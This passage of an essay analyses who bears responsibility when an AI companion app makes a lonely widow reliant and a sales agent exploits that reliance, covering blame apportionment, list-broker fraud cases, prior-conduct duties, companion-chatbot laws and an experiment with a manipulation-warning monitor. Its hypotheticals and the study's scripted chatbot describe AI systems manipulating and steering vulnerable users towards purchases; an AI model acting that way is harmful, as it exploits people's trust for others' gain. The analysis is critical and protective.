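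Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October. A state that sues over an unlawful business practice often doesn't have to prove what the practice did to any one person, so evidence about groups of users may be more useful to it than to a family suing over a relative's death.

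*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida in November to dismiss amended suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The same month, OpenAI asked a federal court in California to dismiss the 41 Tumbler Ridge suits. On 17 December, the California judge is due to hear OpenAI's separate request to have those cases tried in British Columbia.

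## Dividing responsibility between the one who creates a weakness and the one who uses it

In most of the lawsuits against OpenAI, a single system held the whole conversation, so the families knew which company to sue. Suppose that in DIVIDED, different companies own the companion app and the sales agent. Even if Dana can prove that the app caused her reliance, each company can blame the other for her loss.

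### Four arrangements between the two systems

How good these excuses are depends on how the two companies are connected. They might have agreed that the app would build trust and the agent would sell. The app's owner might have sold the sales company a profile from the app's memory, including that Dana is a widow whose husband always handled the money. One company might own both systems. Or the sales agent might have no link with the app's owner and have found Dana by chance through a messaging feature that anyone can use.

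Lawyers and philosophers have several tests for whether someone shares responsibility for harm that another person causes. One is *foreseeability*, or whether the person should have expected roughly this kind of harm. Another is *intervening agency*, or whether someone else's later act breaks the chain of causation. On the traditional view, it does if the act is free, deliberate and informed, which is why a shop that sells a kitchen knife isn't usually responsible for a stabbing. *Enabling* harm means making it possible or easier for someone else to cause it, for example by propping open the street door of a block of flats. *Complicity* means knowingly helping or encouraging someone else to do wrong.

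The table applies each test to the app's owner.

| Arrangement | Foreseeability | Intervening agency | Enabling | Complicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies coordinate | Responsible | Responsible, because the sale carries out a shared plan | Responsible, and for more than enabling | Responsible |
| The app's owner sells a profile | Responsible if it should have guessed the use | Not responsible, if the buyer acted freely | Responsible | Responsible only if it knew the use |
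| One company owns both | Responsible | Responsible, because no outsider intervened | Responsible for doing the harm itself | Doesn't apply, since nobody is their own accomplice |
| The agent happens along | Responsible only if it should have expected such sellers | Not responsible | Slightly responsible at most | Not responsible |

The tests' results differ most for the profile, because the buyer's use of it is both free and easy to predict. The foreseeability test is more convincing here. Selling a lonely widow's profile is wrong because a buyer may exploit her, so the buyer's free choice hardly excuses the owner, just as a thief's choice to steal doesn't excuse the night watchman who left the warehouse unlocked.

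Common ownership raises another problem for intervening agency. Suppose the company that owns both systems turns the app into an independent business, which then sells profiles back to it. Dana has the same conversations and loses the same money. If the sales company's free act broke the chain of causation, the app's owner would escape responsibility through a reorganisation that Dana never noticed. Complicity also works badly inside a single company, because the people who run the app may know nothing about the sales agent. There may then be no individual accomplice, even though the company as a whole had all the facts.

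If the agent comes across Dana by chance, the app's owner has a good defence. Her reliance on the app may not help a stranger persuade her, and could make her less likely to listen to one. The sales company is still responsible if it misleads her about a bad fund. It can't ask for leniency on the grounds that someone else weakened her first, since courts generally expect wrongdoers to take their victims as they find them. But if it neither misled her nor had any reason to suspect her state, it may have completed something bad without deserving blame, like State A in Haeg's Treaty case.

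### Victims sold on as leads

Fraudsters have long divided the work this way. In a *recovery scam*, someone offers to get back money that the victim lost in an earlier fraud, takes a fee and disappears. According to Military Consumer, a US government website, recovery scammers buy lists of people others have already defrauded. *Refund and Recovery Scams*, an archived page from the Federal Trade Commission, calls these "sucker lists". It adds that telemarketers offering recovery services are barred from asking for payment until seven business days after they deliver the money.

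An FTC attorney, Elsie Kappler, told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that recovery scammers know past victims are "really good targets". This could be because the first fraud created a weakness, since a person who has just lost her savings is desperate to get them back. The fraud could also have revealed a weakness she already had, since people who have paid a fraudster once may be more trusting than average. A scammer who buys a list of past victims doesn't need to know which explanation is right.

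American prosecutors have pursued companies that supplied such lists. The Department of Justice's *List Brokerage Firm Pleads Guilty To Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes* reports that Macromark, a Connecticut firm, admitted in 2020 to conspiring with clients who mailed letters promising false cash prizes and "psychic" services. Macromark found lists of likely victims for these clients and helped them sell lists of their own victims to other mailers. It admitted that its lists led to losses of at least $9.5 million. According to the charges, the Iowa Attorney General's office had warned the firm by June 2015 that its clients were deceiving elderly people, but it kept supplying lists.

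Epsilon, a much larger data company, had a database of 100 million American households and used algorithms to predict who would respond to a mailing. The Department of Justice's *Former Senior Executive and Former Sales Manager Convicted of Selling Data* describes the 2024 trial of two former Epsilon employees, Robert Reger and David Lytle, who had sold fraudsters lists of the people most likely to answer their letters. The jury found that both men knew what the clients were doing. According to the Department of Justice, a judge later sentenced Reger to 120 months in prison and Lytle to 48. Epsilon had agreed in 2021 to pay $150 million in penalties and compensation. In January 2026, the two men asked an appeals court to overturn their convictions. *10th Circ. Asked To Overturn Mail Scam Fraud Convictions* (Konieczny, 2026) reports that the judges questioned the conspiracy case against the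 former business manager.

The list sellers were convicted even though they did not write the letters and the fraudsters who wrote them acted freely. Prosecutors relied on complicity and had evidence that the sellers knew about the fraud. The cases support holding the app's owner responsible if it knowingly sells Dana's profile to a fraudster. They help her much less if the buyer is a lawful fund company with high fees, or if the app's owner never asks what its buyers do. A rule based only on knowledge rewards a company for not asking. Holding the company responsible for risks it should have foreseen removes that reward, and a warning like the one from Iowa can give it actual knowledge of such a risk.

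### Dividing a chance of loss

Suppose that Dana's chance of losing money is 0 with neither stage, 0.02 with the setup alone, 0.10 with the request alone and 0.50 with both. (The numbers are invented.) The separate effects add up to only 0.12. The rest belongs to the combination:

0.50 − 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.38

More than three quarters of the risk (0.38 of 0.50) therefore exists only because the two stages came together. One way to divide the risk between the two parties is to measure how much it would fall if only one of them had behaved differently. It falls to 0.10 without the setup, a difference of 0.40, and to 0.02 without the request, a difference of 0.48. These differences add up to 0.88, more than the 0.50 to be divided, because each includes the full 0.38. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), which compares rules for dividing blame among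 agents that act together, finds that this kind of rule can assign them too much blame.

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids counting the 0.38 twice. A party's Shapley value is its average contribution across every possible order of adding the parties one at a time.

| Order | Setup adds | Request adds |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, then request | 0.02 | 0.48 |
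| Request, then setup | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The setup came first, and the reverse order is included only so that neither party's share depends on when it acted. With two parties, each gets its separate effect plus half of the additional effect of combining them, so the setup gets 0.02 + 0.19 = 0.21 and the request gets 0.10 + 0.19 = 0.29. If Dana lost $50,000 and a court used these proportions, the app's owner would pay $21,000 and the sales company $29,000.

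Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, recommend the Shapley value as a benchmark for courts. It is the only rule with four properties they consider suitable for the law. First, the shares add up to the whole loss. Second, a party that never makes a difference pays nothing. Third, parties in identical positions pay the same. Fourth, if a loss consists of separate parts, dividing each part and adding up the results gives the same shares as dividing the whole. The method also works in the case of the two fires, where the but-for test fails, and makes each fire-setter pay half.

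*On Blame Attribution* points out that the Shapley value doesn't satisfy even a weak form of the principle that, roughly, an agent shouldn't get more blame for performing better. The paper's alternative, *average participation*, satisfies a weak form and never over-blames anyone, but its shares needn't add up to the total blame. That might suit an engineer who wants to know which agent to improve, but it suits a court less well because Dana would have to bear whatever the rule left unassigned.

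### Why a causal share is not a share of blame

The Shapley calculation does not measure wrongdoing. Dana's loss also required her own agreement, so we could add her as a third party without whom the loss is always 0. Averaging over all six orders then gives the setup about 0.14, the request about 0.18 and Dana, the victim, about 0.19, the largest causal share. Anyone using the method to divide damages first has to decide on other grounds who belongs in the calculation.

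Shares also change with the number of people involved. Ferey and Dehez discuss three polluters, where the damage requires the first and at least one of the others. The first is assigned two thirds of the damage and the others a sixth each. One companion app and two sales agents would divide Dana's loss the same way if it required the app and at least one agent. With nine agents, the app's share would be nine tenths and each agent's would be one ninetieth, whereas a single agent would have had half. It would be absurd if a sales company could make itself almost blameless by inviting eight rivals to exploit the same widow. Unlike damages, blame need not have a fixed total. Some philosophers use the term "pie fallacy" for the assumption that there is a fixed amount of responsibility for each outcome, so that a bigger slice for one person leaves less for the others.

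The app's owner has the opposite complaint, because its share rises from a half to nine tenths even though it did nothing differently. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein describes "proportionality luck", a kind of moral luck that arises if blame follows the proportion of an outcome that a person caused. Anyone who dislikes letting luck decide how much blame people deserve has a reason to separate blame from causal shares.

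What the parties knew matters too. According to Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, an agent's blameworthiness depends on how much it believed it could reduce the risk and on what doing so would have cost. In simplified form,

blameworthiness = believed reduction in risk × (N − extra cost) / N

where N is larger than any of the costs and determines how much they count. If the agent's beliefs were unacceptable, as a drunk driver's might be, we can use the beliefs it ought to have had.

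Suppose the app's owner should have thought there was a 5 percent chance that a sales agent would approach Dana, and so should have expected the setup to raise her risk from 0.005 to 0.044. If the owner could have avoided this without any sacrifice, its blameworthiness is 0.039, compared with 0.40 if it knew that the agent was coming. The causal share is 0.21 in both cases, since the same things happened to Dana. Blame can fall just as sharply when avoiding the harm would require a large sacrifice. The workers who spent months gaining victims' trust in the Myanmar scam compound contributed heavily to the harm, but those who had been trafficked might have faced violence if they refused.

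Friedenberg and Halpern set out to fill a gap in this formula. Imagine 100 fishermen by a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects enough of the others to overfish that he believes he can't change the outcome, so the formula gives him almost no blame. A list broker could similarly say that the fraudster would have bought the names elsewhere. Friedenberg and Halpern first assess the group's blameworthiness, accounting for how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate, and then divide it using the Shapley value. The arithmetic is the same as in Dana's case, but the quantity they divide already reflects beliefs and costs.

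Some philosophers doubt that causal shares exist. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue that causation doesn't come in degrees and that the proposed measures of it produce very different results. With Dana's numbers, the setup's share of the total is 45 percent if we compare how much the risk would fall without each stage, 17 percent if we compare how much risk each stage creates by itself, and 42 percent by the Shapley value. The legal philosopher Michael Moore would give more weight to the request because it was closer in time to the loss. Baron and colleagues think we can hold people more or less culpable without choosing among these measures, by relying directly on facts such as how much harm each person caused. That is hard to do for the 0.38 in DIVIDED, because neither company caused any separate part of it.

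Legal systems differ in how they divide liability. UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability* explains that Canadian provinces divide it by relative blameworthiness, meaning how far each party fell below the standard of care, rather than by causal power. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an American summary of tort law, recommends dividing a loss first by causation and then by responsibility. Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) shows that a weighted version of the Shapley value matches this procedure. If a court judged the sales company three times as blameworthy as the app's owner, the sales company would take three quarters of the 0.38. Each would still answer for its separate effect, bringing the sales company's total share to 0.385 and the app owner's to 0.115.

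### Who answers when the actors are AI systems

Neither the companion app nor the sales agent could repay Dana's savings, even if they could deserve blame, which is doubtful. Beckers (2023) proposes a definition of moral responsibility under which an AI system must have caused the outcome and been aware, in some form, that its action might have moral consequences. The app could easily meet the causal condition, but it is much less clear whether it was aware of anything in the relevant sense.

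She has to look to the companies behind the systems. A *developer* trains the model, a *deployer* builds it into a product and offers it to the public, and an *operator* runs the product from day to day. One company may do all of this, or three may split the work. What each could have foreseen depends on the work it did. The developer knows what its training rewarded, which matters a great deal if it scored conversations by sales, as in TRAINED. The deployer decides whether a sales agent may reach people through a companion app. The operator receives the complaints and can see that users who talk past midnight have started buying funds.

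A developer whose general-purpose model ends up in both systems may not have known that anyone would put them together. Its position is then similar to that of the app's owner when an unconnected agent comes along by chance. That changes once deployers report the pattern. Friedenberg and Halpern's cost term now counts against the developer if one change to the model would protect millions of users, whereas deployers would each have to build their own safeguards. But a deployer that removes the developer's safeguards, or instructs the model to sell to lonely people, has made a choice that the developer may have been unable to prevent.

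Automation also makes intervening agency harder to apply. Suppose the sales company released its agent in January, Dana began to rely on the companion app in March, and the agent approached her in April. Nobody at the sales company made a decision about her after she became vulnerable. If only a person's free act can break the chain of causation, the sales company did not break it in April. If the agent's request counts as the company's act, the company did intervene, but the act was hardly deliberate and informed, because nobody there had heard of Dana. Either way, this test protects the app's owner less than it would if a human salesman had read her profile and decided to ring her.

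The rules on payment can matter more to Dana than how responsibility is divided. Under *joint and several liability*, she can collect the full $50,000 from either company, which must then recover the other's share. UBC Wiki contrasts this with Australia's system of proportionate liability, under which each party owes only its own share. If the sales company has gone bankrupt, Dana would get $50,000 from the app's owner under joint and several liability, but only $21,000 under proportionate liability. Joint liability can be harsh on a company that played a small part, but two firms that profit from a divided process are better placed than Dana to check whether their partners can pay.

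### The person who was manipulated

Massimo Renzo, who defines manipulation as interfering with someone's responses to reasons, argues that being manipulated can change a person's liability for harm. In his main example, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca tries to kill Clint to save many lives. Renzo accepts that she is as responsible as she would be if an optical illusion or someone's honest mistake had misled her, because she reasons equally well in each case. But he argues that her liability differs because Al wronged her by deliberately misleading her, and so owes it to her to bear the costs of her mistake. If Clint can save himself by harming either Al or Bianca, he should therefore harm Al.

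Renzo calls this the Pre-emption Principle. It applies when a manipulator, acting culpably or recklessly, intentionally makes a person's apparent reasons differ from her real ones. But Bianca becomes liable if harming Al wouldn't save Clint. She also remains liable for anything her false beliefs wouldn't have justified. If she uses a grenade when a gun would do, and so endangers a bystander, she can't make Al bear the harm needed to protect the bystander.

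The principle could shift costs between the companies in DIVIDED. Suppose the app's owner has the app falsely tell the sales agent that Dana is an experienced investor who has asked for a high-risk fund, and the sales company reasonably relies on this. The sales company is then in a position like Bianca's, so the app's owner should pay, and the sales company should pay only if the app's owner can't. If the app comforted Dana sincerely and misled nobody, the principle doesn't shift any costs. Renzo is inclined to accept a broader version that also covers people who recklessly mislead others without intending to, but he doesn't defend it.

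Both companies may argue that the decision was Dana's. English criminal law sometimes accepts this kind of argument. In 2007 the House of Lords held that a dealer who supplies heroin is never guilty of manslaughter if a fully informed and responsible adult freely injects it and dies. But a victim's choice doesn't always have this effect. In *R v Wallace*, an acid attack left a man paralysed and in constant pain, and he later chose euthanasia in Belgium. The trial judge held that his choice and his doctors' actions broke the chain of causation, but the Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in 2018 and left the question to a jury. Dana's choice is less free than the heroin user's if the sales agent hid its commission, and the agent succeeded partly because the app had weakened her judgement.

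Renzo's method gives a more exact answer by asking what losses Dana would have had to bear if her apparent reasons had been accurate. If the agent told her that the fund was cheap and suited her, and she invested the amount it recommended, she should not have to bear the loss. If it recommended $5,000 and she invested $50,000 against its advice, she may be responsible for some of the difference. Renzo himself applies the principle to similar losses. He says that someone who manipulates a person into buying a needlessly expensive insurance policy owes her the extra cost, and that someone who manipulates a person into becoming estranged from her family must help to reconcile them.

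The principle doesn't help Dana if nobody misled her. Suppose she knows about the commission and thinks the fund is bad, but buys it because she is afraid of losing the companion. Her apparent reasons match her real ones, and Renzo limits his argument to people who were misled about their reasons. A court that followed *Thorne v Kennedy* might still set the sale aside, because Thorne also understood that her agreement was bad for her. The two approaches differ on whether knowing the facts is enough to make the decision, and therefore the loss, Dana's own.

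## Whether a conversational AI must undo a vulnerability it did not mean to create

In UNWITTING, Dana has come to rely on the assistant, but nobody has asked her for anything. The company only meant to build a pleasant product. If the company must still do something about her reliance, the most obvious reason is that its product caused it.

A *prior-conduct duty* is a duty to prevent or reduce harm from a danger that one's own earlier conduct created, even if that conduct was blameless. An AI assistant may be unable to have duties, so this one would fall on the company, which would meet it mostly by changing what the assistant does.

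### The smouldering mattress

In *R v Miller* (1983), English criminal law recognised a duty to counteract a danger that one has created by accident. Ziff (1984) recounts the facts in *A Comment on R. v. Miller*. Miller was squatting in an empty house and fell asleep while smoking. He woke to find his mattress smouldering, moved to the next room and went back to sleep. The fire spread, and a jury convicted him of arson.

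Miller was asleep when he set the mattress alight, so that alone couldn't make him guilty. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because he failed to act after discovering the fire, when he could have called the fire brigade. Lord Diplock reasoned that someone who discovers he has created a danger can be criminally liable for failing to take steps within his power to counteract it. Ziff points out that the duty is only to take reasonable steps, not to guarantee that no damage occurs.

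The Court of Appeal's *R v Evans* (2009) widened the principle. Gemma Evans gave heroin to her half-sister, who was nearly 17 and injected herself. Evans recognised the signs of an overdose but was afraid of getting into trouble, so she put the girl to bed instead of calling for help. The girl died. Supplying the drug couldn't by itself make Evans guilty of manslaughter. But the court held that she had a duty to act once she knew, or should have known, that a situation she had "created or contributed to" threatened a life, even though her half-sister had chosen to inject the heroin.

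Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets out a similar rule for civil cases in the United States. If someone's earlier conduct, even if lawful, creates a continuing risk of physical harm "of a type characteristic of the conduct", they must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm. Jotwell gives the example of a doctor who fitted a patient with the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, before its dangers came to light. The doctor did nothing wrong at the time, but must warn her once the risks are known.

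Applied to Dana, the argument runs as follows:

1. The conversations made Dana vulnerable, and this puts her in danger of serious harm.
2. The company knows this or ought to know it.
3. The company can reduce the danger at a reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who creates a danger, even blamelessly, must take reasonable steps to reduce it once they know or ought to know of it and can do so at a reasonable cost.
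5. Therefore the company must take reasonable steps to reduce the danger to Dana.

The first premise is hard to prove for any one user, although trials show that users can become dependent on a chatbot. It also has to limit which dangers count. Under section 39, a man who takes a friend to a basketball game has no duty to help if the friend falls down the stairs, because falls are not a characteristic risk of going to a game. Reliance follows much more naturally from nightly comfort than a fall does from a basketball game. The characteristic dangers of that reliance include a bad recommendation made through the assistant, but not a dishonest roofer at Dana's front door.

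The second premise is awkward here because Miller saw his own mattress burning, while probably nobody at the company has read Dana's messages. The company may still know roughly how common such cases are. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT users in a given week, or roughly one in 700, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A landlord who knew that one in 700 of his flats had a smouldering mattress, but not which ones, ought to fit smoke alarms in all of them.

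Saying that the company fails to act may even be too generous. Ziff compares Miller with Fagan, a motorist who accidentally stopped his car on a police officer's foot and left it there after learning what he had done. The court treated this as one continuing act, which became an assault when Fagan decided not to move the car. The assistant likewise goes on comforting Dana every evening, so if the company knows the effect and changes nothing, it is doing more than leaving an old danger in place.

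### From burning houses to feelings

These rules are about physical danger. Miller burned a house, Evans's half-sister died, and section 39 is limited to physical harm. Section 39 might cover a user whose reliance on a chatbot kept her from seeking help when she was suicidal, but it wouldn't cover Dana if all she stood to lose was money and her sister's company.

There are good reasons for the limit. People create feelings in each other all the time, and a law that made everyone repair them would be intolerable. Someone who ends a love affair may leave the other person miserable and easy to exploit, but doesn't have to stay until they recover. Even so, most of us would think badly of someone who asked their ex for a loan a week later, so emotional states do seem to create duties, though weaker ones.

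Dana's reliance also differs from Miller's mattress fire. The fire benefited nobody, and Miller could have put it out without asking anyone. Dana values the evenings that made her reliant, and her attachments are hers to decide. The argument from prior conduct therefore gives the company a strong reason to keep her reliance from harming her, but a much weaker reason to end it.

American courts may not help her much even in cases of physical harm. According to Jotwell, 32 jurisdictions have adopted the continuing-risk rule, but only courts in Texas and West Virginia cite it often. The rule also establishes only a duty of care, so a driver whose car has stalled might reasonably stay where he is, and a company might reasonably leave some users alone.

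### Who is best placed to help

Goodin's *Protecting the Vulnerable* reaches a similar conclusion without asking who caused the weakness. It begins with the special duties that people accept towards family, friends and colleagues. Goodin thinks these duties come from the other person's dependence on us, though many would say they come from promises or from roles we have chosen. If Goodin is right, we owe something similar to strangers who are especially vulnerable to our choices.

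Who should help depends partly on who is able to. *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes Goodin on "your special ability to help" and gives the example of a passenger who stops breathing on a plane. The responsibility falls first on anyone who knows how to resuscitate him, even though they did nothing to cause the emergency. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* also quotes Goodin's view that these responsibilities "precede and constrain any bargain" between the parties. On that view, the company couldn't escape its duty by having Dana accept terms of service that leave her to look after herself.

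In *Government house utilitarianism*, Goodin separates responsibility as blame from responsibility as a task. The distinction suits UNWITTING, where there may be nobody to blame, but the assistant still has something to do. The assistant is there at eleven at night, when Dana is loneliest. Her sister could give her company that the assistant can't, but doesn't know anything is wrong. The assistant's task may therefore be mainly to help Dana get back in touch with her sister.

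The two arguments reach different conclusions when the company didn't cause the weakness. Suppose Dana had become dependent on a rival's app, which closed, and she then turned to this assistant. The argument from prior conduct gives the assistant's maker no duty to help her recover. Goodin's argument gives it one if it is well placed to help. But if two companies could help her equally well and only one had made her dependent, prior conduct would explain why that one should do it. In UNWITTING, the company caused her reliance and is well placed to help, so both arguments support a duty to do so.

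### What the company might have to do

*De-escalation* here means steps that make a user less vulnerable or keep the vulnerability from being used. A company could take any of five steps, and a duty to take one doesn't imply a duty to take them all.

The minimum duty is not to use Dana's reliance. That rules out selling her the fund, as well as smaller requests such as asking her to stay a little longer when she says goodnight. The company would lose only what it could have gained from her weakness. It would also have to keep partners from using her trust, since a deal with a fund company could quickly turn UNWITTING into OPPORTUNISTIC.

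The assistant could also tell her that they have talked nearly every evening for three weeks, and that this can make its suggestions harder to judge. She would then know about the link that was hidden from her in OPPORTUNISTIC. But knowing may not protect her. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than a quarter of participants noticed an AI system steering them towards sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference. In another experiment it cites, people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

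A third step is to delay consequential requests. If Dana's savings come up late at night, the assistant could suggest waiting until the weekend. Waiting works well against relief or tiredness, which soon pass. Trust built over three weeks will not fade by the weekend, so a delay would help her mainly if she used it to ask someone else. Delay could also do harm in an emergency, for example if she had just given her bank details to a fraudster and needed to block her account.

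The assistant could also point her to other people, such as her sister or a bereavement group. With somewhere else to turn, she could refuse the assistant more easily. But a fixed rule may do this badly. According to The Decoder, Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire. If Dana mentions her husband's birthday and the assistant replies with the number of a counselling service, she may feel that it wants to be rid of her.

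The most intrusive step is to reduce Dana's reliance directly. The assistant could become less warm, keep conversations short or stop asking how her day went. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people assigned to relationship-avoiding models were less sad when the conversations ended. But those participants had a reserved assistant from the start, and a warm assistant turning cool could feel very different to Dana.

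### Ways the help could go wrong

The assistant might misread her. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model rarely knows a user's full situation. Even experts disagree about what a good reply looks like. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers in mental health conversations, including ones about emotional reliance, agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

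Because few users are too attached, a detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 0.15 percent of users are too attached, and that a hypothetical detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would flag 135 of the 150 who are too attached and about 1,000 who aren't, so only about 12 percent of the people it flagged would have the problem.

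Whether to act on such a flag depends on the response being considered. With these numbers, a response does more good than harm only if it helps an attached user at least 7.4 times as much as it hurts a user whom the detector has misread. Asking Dana whether she has spoken to her sister lately easily meets that threshold, because a misread user who is happy can just say yes, but cutting off her evening conversations almost certainly doesn't. The company doesn't need a detector to avoid making use of users' reliance, since it can apply that rule to everyone.

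Steering Dana's feelings again may itself be manipulation. Suppose the assistant secretly becomes a little duller each evening so that she loses interest. Susser and colleagues would probably count this as manipulation even if it did her good, as they do when friends secretly plant articles to stop someone drinking. Training could make the problem worse, because a system scored on how quickly lonely users stop writing might learn to make them feel unwelcome.

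The objection is convincing against secret weaning, but not against the assistant explaining its concern, asking Dana whether she would like to talk less often, and following the plan she chooses. She might agree only because she trusts the assistant, which would then still be relying on the trust it had created. But she would know the plan's purpose and could change her mind later.

Sudden withdrawal can also hurt users, as it did when Replika removed erotic role-play. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users said they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored the older model for paying subscribers. Even if these users were a minority, a company can't assume that switching off a warm model is the safe choice.

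This is a reason to reduce reliance carefully, rather than to do nothing. Doctors usually lower the dose gradually when a patient has become dependent on a painkiller. A company that plans to retire a model could likewise give plenty of notice, let users keep their conversations and encourage them to make other arrangements. The argument from prior conduct would require some of this even if the company retired the model for purely commercial reasons, because the company created the attachment that makes the loss painful.

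Finally, Dana may want the bond. She is an adult, the evenings comfort her, and people don't usually think a friendship should end because one friend has come to need the other. In *Claude's constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, Askell and Carlsmith treat reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. They add that Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

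If Dana understood what the evenings were doing and still wanted them, the company would have little reason to wean her off them. It would still have to avoid exploiting her, because her consent to the closeness wouldn't cover that. *R v Evans* suggests that choice counts for less as the danger grows. Evans had to call for help even though her half-sister had chosen to take the heroin. That duty arose because the girl was dying, whereas Dana is only putting off a phone call. Asking Dana what she would endorse on reflection is also unreliable if the assistant does the asking, because she may say what she thinks will keep it friendly. Her answer would be better evidence after a week away or a talk with her sister.

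### What developers and lawmakers now require

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to respond differently to emotional reliance. The company distinguishes healthy use from exclusive attachment that harms a user's relationships or well-being, or leads them to neglect their obligations. When a user shows signs of such attachment, ChatGPT is supposed to encourage contact with other people. OpenAI also added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

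One of its sample replies is to a user who says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model says it is "really glad you enjoy talking with me", explains that it is there to add to what people give the user, not replace it, asks what makes these conversations easier, and offers to be there "anytime". The reply points the user towards other people, but expressing a feeling and promising constant availability may strengthen the user's bond with the model.

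OpenAI estimates that the update cut replies that broke its rules on emotional reliance by about 80 percent. In 507 difficult test conversations, clinicians found 42 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Both figures measure the model's replies. They don't measure whether users became less reliant on it or called their families, the outcomes that a duty to reduce the danger is meant to achieve.

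OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, also commits the company to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". If OpenAI keeps this commitment, much of the incentive behind TRAINED disappears. The commitment has less effect on UNWITTING, where the company never aimed at reliance. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's staff, acknowledges that the behaviour of the company's models comes partly from design decisions and partly from the unintended ways those decisions generalise. After that admission, it would be hard for the company to claim that it couldn't have foreseen an unplanned bond.

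Two American states have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also requires a suicide protocol, and a notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. For users whom the operator knows to be minors, it adds a reminder every three hours to take a break. It also allows people injured by a violation to sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

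These provisions would do little for Dana. She isn't suicidal, she knows that the assistant is a machine, and she rarely talks to it for three hours at a stretch. Neither law, as passed, requires an operator to reduce an adult's reliance or to stop using that reliance to sell things. The EU's ban on harmful manipulation probably doesn't cover UNWITTING either. For now, the duty to help her is therefore mostly moral, apart from whatever companies have promised.

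### A warning while the conversation is going on

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether a separate program can protect people from an assistant that is steering them. They randomly assigned 150 American adults to five groups of 30. Everyone used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten points across the two tasks, the researchers had the chatbot use a manipulative technique, such as flattery, a claim of personal experience, or a warmer description of one brand. Each time, participants could choose whether to follow the chatbot's suggestion.

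One group had no protection. Two groups read about the techniques beforehand, and one of them also wrote an example. For the other two, an animated dog on the screen barked and showed a question about the message when a second AI model detected a technique. One of these groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to write an answer before continuing.

| Group | Manipulative suggestions followed |
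|---|---|
| No protection | 71.7 percent |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0 percent |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3 percent |
| Warning that could be dismissed | 53.7 percent |
| Warning that required an answer | 63.0 percent |

Only the warning that people could dismiss made a statistically significant difference. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13 percent of those who saw the dismissible warning. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit from the briefings. The two warning groups did not differ significantly, so the experiment also doesn't show that requiring an answer makes a warning worse.

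The participants who more often resisted manipulation didn't seem to notice more of it. They could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 percent of all participants flagged none of the scripted techniques, and the warnings did not increase flagging. The warnings may have made people wary of every suggestion, including good ones. Comparing the groups' choices after ordinary messages, which the tasks also included, would help to test this.

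Participants who could dismiss the dog's warnings saw about 13 on average, and about four of those were false alarms that followed messages the researchers hadn't scripted to be manipulative. People may learn to ignore a dog that is wrong about a third of the time, especially if they use it for months instead of the 30 to 40 minutes that this study took.

The experiment is good evidence that a well-timed warning can weaken a request, but we can learn much less from it about undoing a vulnerability. The participants had no relationship with the chatbot and didn't have to stay in the hotel. If Dana were buying the fund out of dependence rather than trust, a warning might not stop her even if she believed it. She might also resent the cartoon dog for warning her about her only source of comfort.

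To test de-escalation directly, researchers could recruit people who already rely on a companion and randomly assign some of them to an assistant that openly discusses their reliance and helps them plan more time with other people. The rest would keep the assistant they had. After a few months, researchers could compare the groups' loneliness, contact with others, and readiness to agree to a harmless request. They would also need to record how many people in the first group moved to another app, because the intervention wouldn't protect Dana if it drove her to an app with fewer safeguards.

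Any program that watches for vulnerability also creates a risk. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their monitor as a second layer of persuasion, which someone with other motives could use to steer people instead of defending them, so they want independent auditors to check it. In their study, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the manipulative suggestions and less likely to report noticing manipulation. A monitor that read millions of conversations could thus be used to identify the people who are easiest to steer. A company that kept those records would have something close to the lists that Epsilon's employees sold to fraudsters. The researchers therefore want the monitor to run on the user's device.
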